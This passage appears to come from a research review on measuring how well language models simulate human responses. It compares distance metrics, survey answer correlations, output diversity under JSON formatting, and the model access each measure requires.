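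Results for a population and for individuals can also differ. Descriptions of the participants didn't help predict individuals' choices in Psych-201, but Binz and colleagues note that earlier studies used such descriptions to get human-like results for whole populations. This can happen because errors about individuals can cancel out in the total, as the two-group example shows.

Even two measures of the same distance can give different impressions. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with those of human experts in a security survey. The answers looked similar by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but a score based on chi-square showed large mismatches for most models, which gave too much probability to rare options. Chi-square divides each squared error by the expected share, so errors on rare options count heavily. Suppose 1 percent of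 people choose an option and a model gives it 10 percent. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the Jensen–Shannon similarity (one minus the divergence, in nats) is 0.98, while the chi-square score, 1/(1 + χ²), is only 0.55 if computed from the shares.

A model can match people's answers on every question and still make the links between one person's answers too weak, as in the example of the two laws. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found the opposite mistake, with models' answers to different questions more rigidly correlated than people's. The distance between models' and people's correlation patterns was 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between groups of people.

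Some apparent disagreements may come only from the format of the answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to name one thing from a category, in either plain text or JSON, a structured data format, and found that the answers were less varied in JSON. Shapira and colleagues read people's predicted decisions from a half-finished piece of JSON, while most diversity tests use free text, so comparing their results also means comparing two formats.

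### A study across many models

The largest published correlations are between survey performance and general ability. Across eight models, Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, 0.86 with GPQA Diamond (a set of difficult science questions), 0.79 with a test of following instructions, 0.71 with users' ratings of chatbots and 0.48 with competition mathematics.

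Given these figures, simply correlating scores on the five measures across models could be misleading. Larger models tend to know more, so they may score better on surveys, choices and loss together, even if post-training affects each measure differently. A high correlation between the scores would then mainly reflect model size. Researchers should instead correlate the changes in scores from each base model to its post-trained version.

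The 120 pairs that Shapira and colleagues collected would be a good starting point for a study comparing the measures. The study would need to use the same prompt format across measures, treat models from one family as related, and set a human target for diversity. If changes in loss on ordinary text predicted changes on the other measures, researchers could use that one test, which takes little compute, for most purposes. Otherwise, each use of a simulator would need its own test.

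### What each measure requires

The measures also differ in the access they need. Anyone with a model's weights can run all of them. For a closed model, a researcher may get the probabilities of some tokens, or only the text of its replies. The last row of the table covers the search for a hidden predictor, which needs the most access but isn't one of the five measures.

| Measure | Detects | Misses | Requires |
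|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on human text | Any difference from people's text, if it is common enough to affect the average | Rare errors, and narrowness in the model's own long texts | Token probabilities for a text that the researcher supplies |
| Survey answers | A wrong split between answers | Poor fit between one person's answers, and errors about groups if the test covers only the whole population | Samples or stated percentages |
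| Choices in experiments | Failure to predict a person from their record | Whether the model can act like that person | Token probabilities for the permitted choices, or many samples per choice |
| Response to author, date, genre or examples | Too little change, or change in the wrong direction | Errors that are the same in every context | Token probabilities for supplied text, or samples and real texts from each context |
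| Output diversity | Repetition and narrowness | Whether the variety matches people's | Samples |
| Soft prompts | Ability that ordinary prompts fail to bring out | Ability that the search fails to find | Weights |

Samples can replace token probabilities when there are only a few options. If a model chooses between two answers, 100 samples give its probability to within about 5 percentage points, which is good enough for many surveys. Samples are less reliable for estimating the loss, because it is very sensitive to rare choices. A choice with a probability of 1 percent has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 samples, which would make the estimated loss on that choice infinite.

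Researchers can't estimate a model's loss on ordinary human text by sampling, so they need the model's token probabilities. A base model with a perplexity of 13 gives a typical 20-token reply a probability of about one in 10²², and no researcher could draw enough samples to see that reply even once.

When a closed model returns only text, researchers can still test its survey answers, output diversity and imitation of known authors. They can also test its choices between a few options if they can pay for enough samples. The JSON study needs only text replies, four per prompt in each format, but it compares each model's answers with those of other models, so it can't show whether a model's answers are like people's.

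None of these tests can show what post-training changed if the base version isn't public. Shapira and colleagues had to leave out closed models for this reason, so all 120 of their pairs have open weights. Sorensen and colleagues point out that access to the base version is restricted for many proprietary models, and ask whether companies could offer models that match people's distributions without giving up safety limits. A developer could at least run the tests on both versions and publish the scores without releasing the base model.
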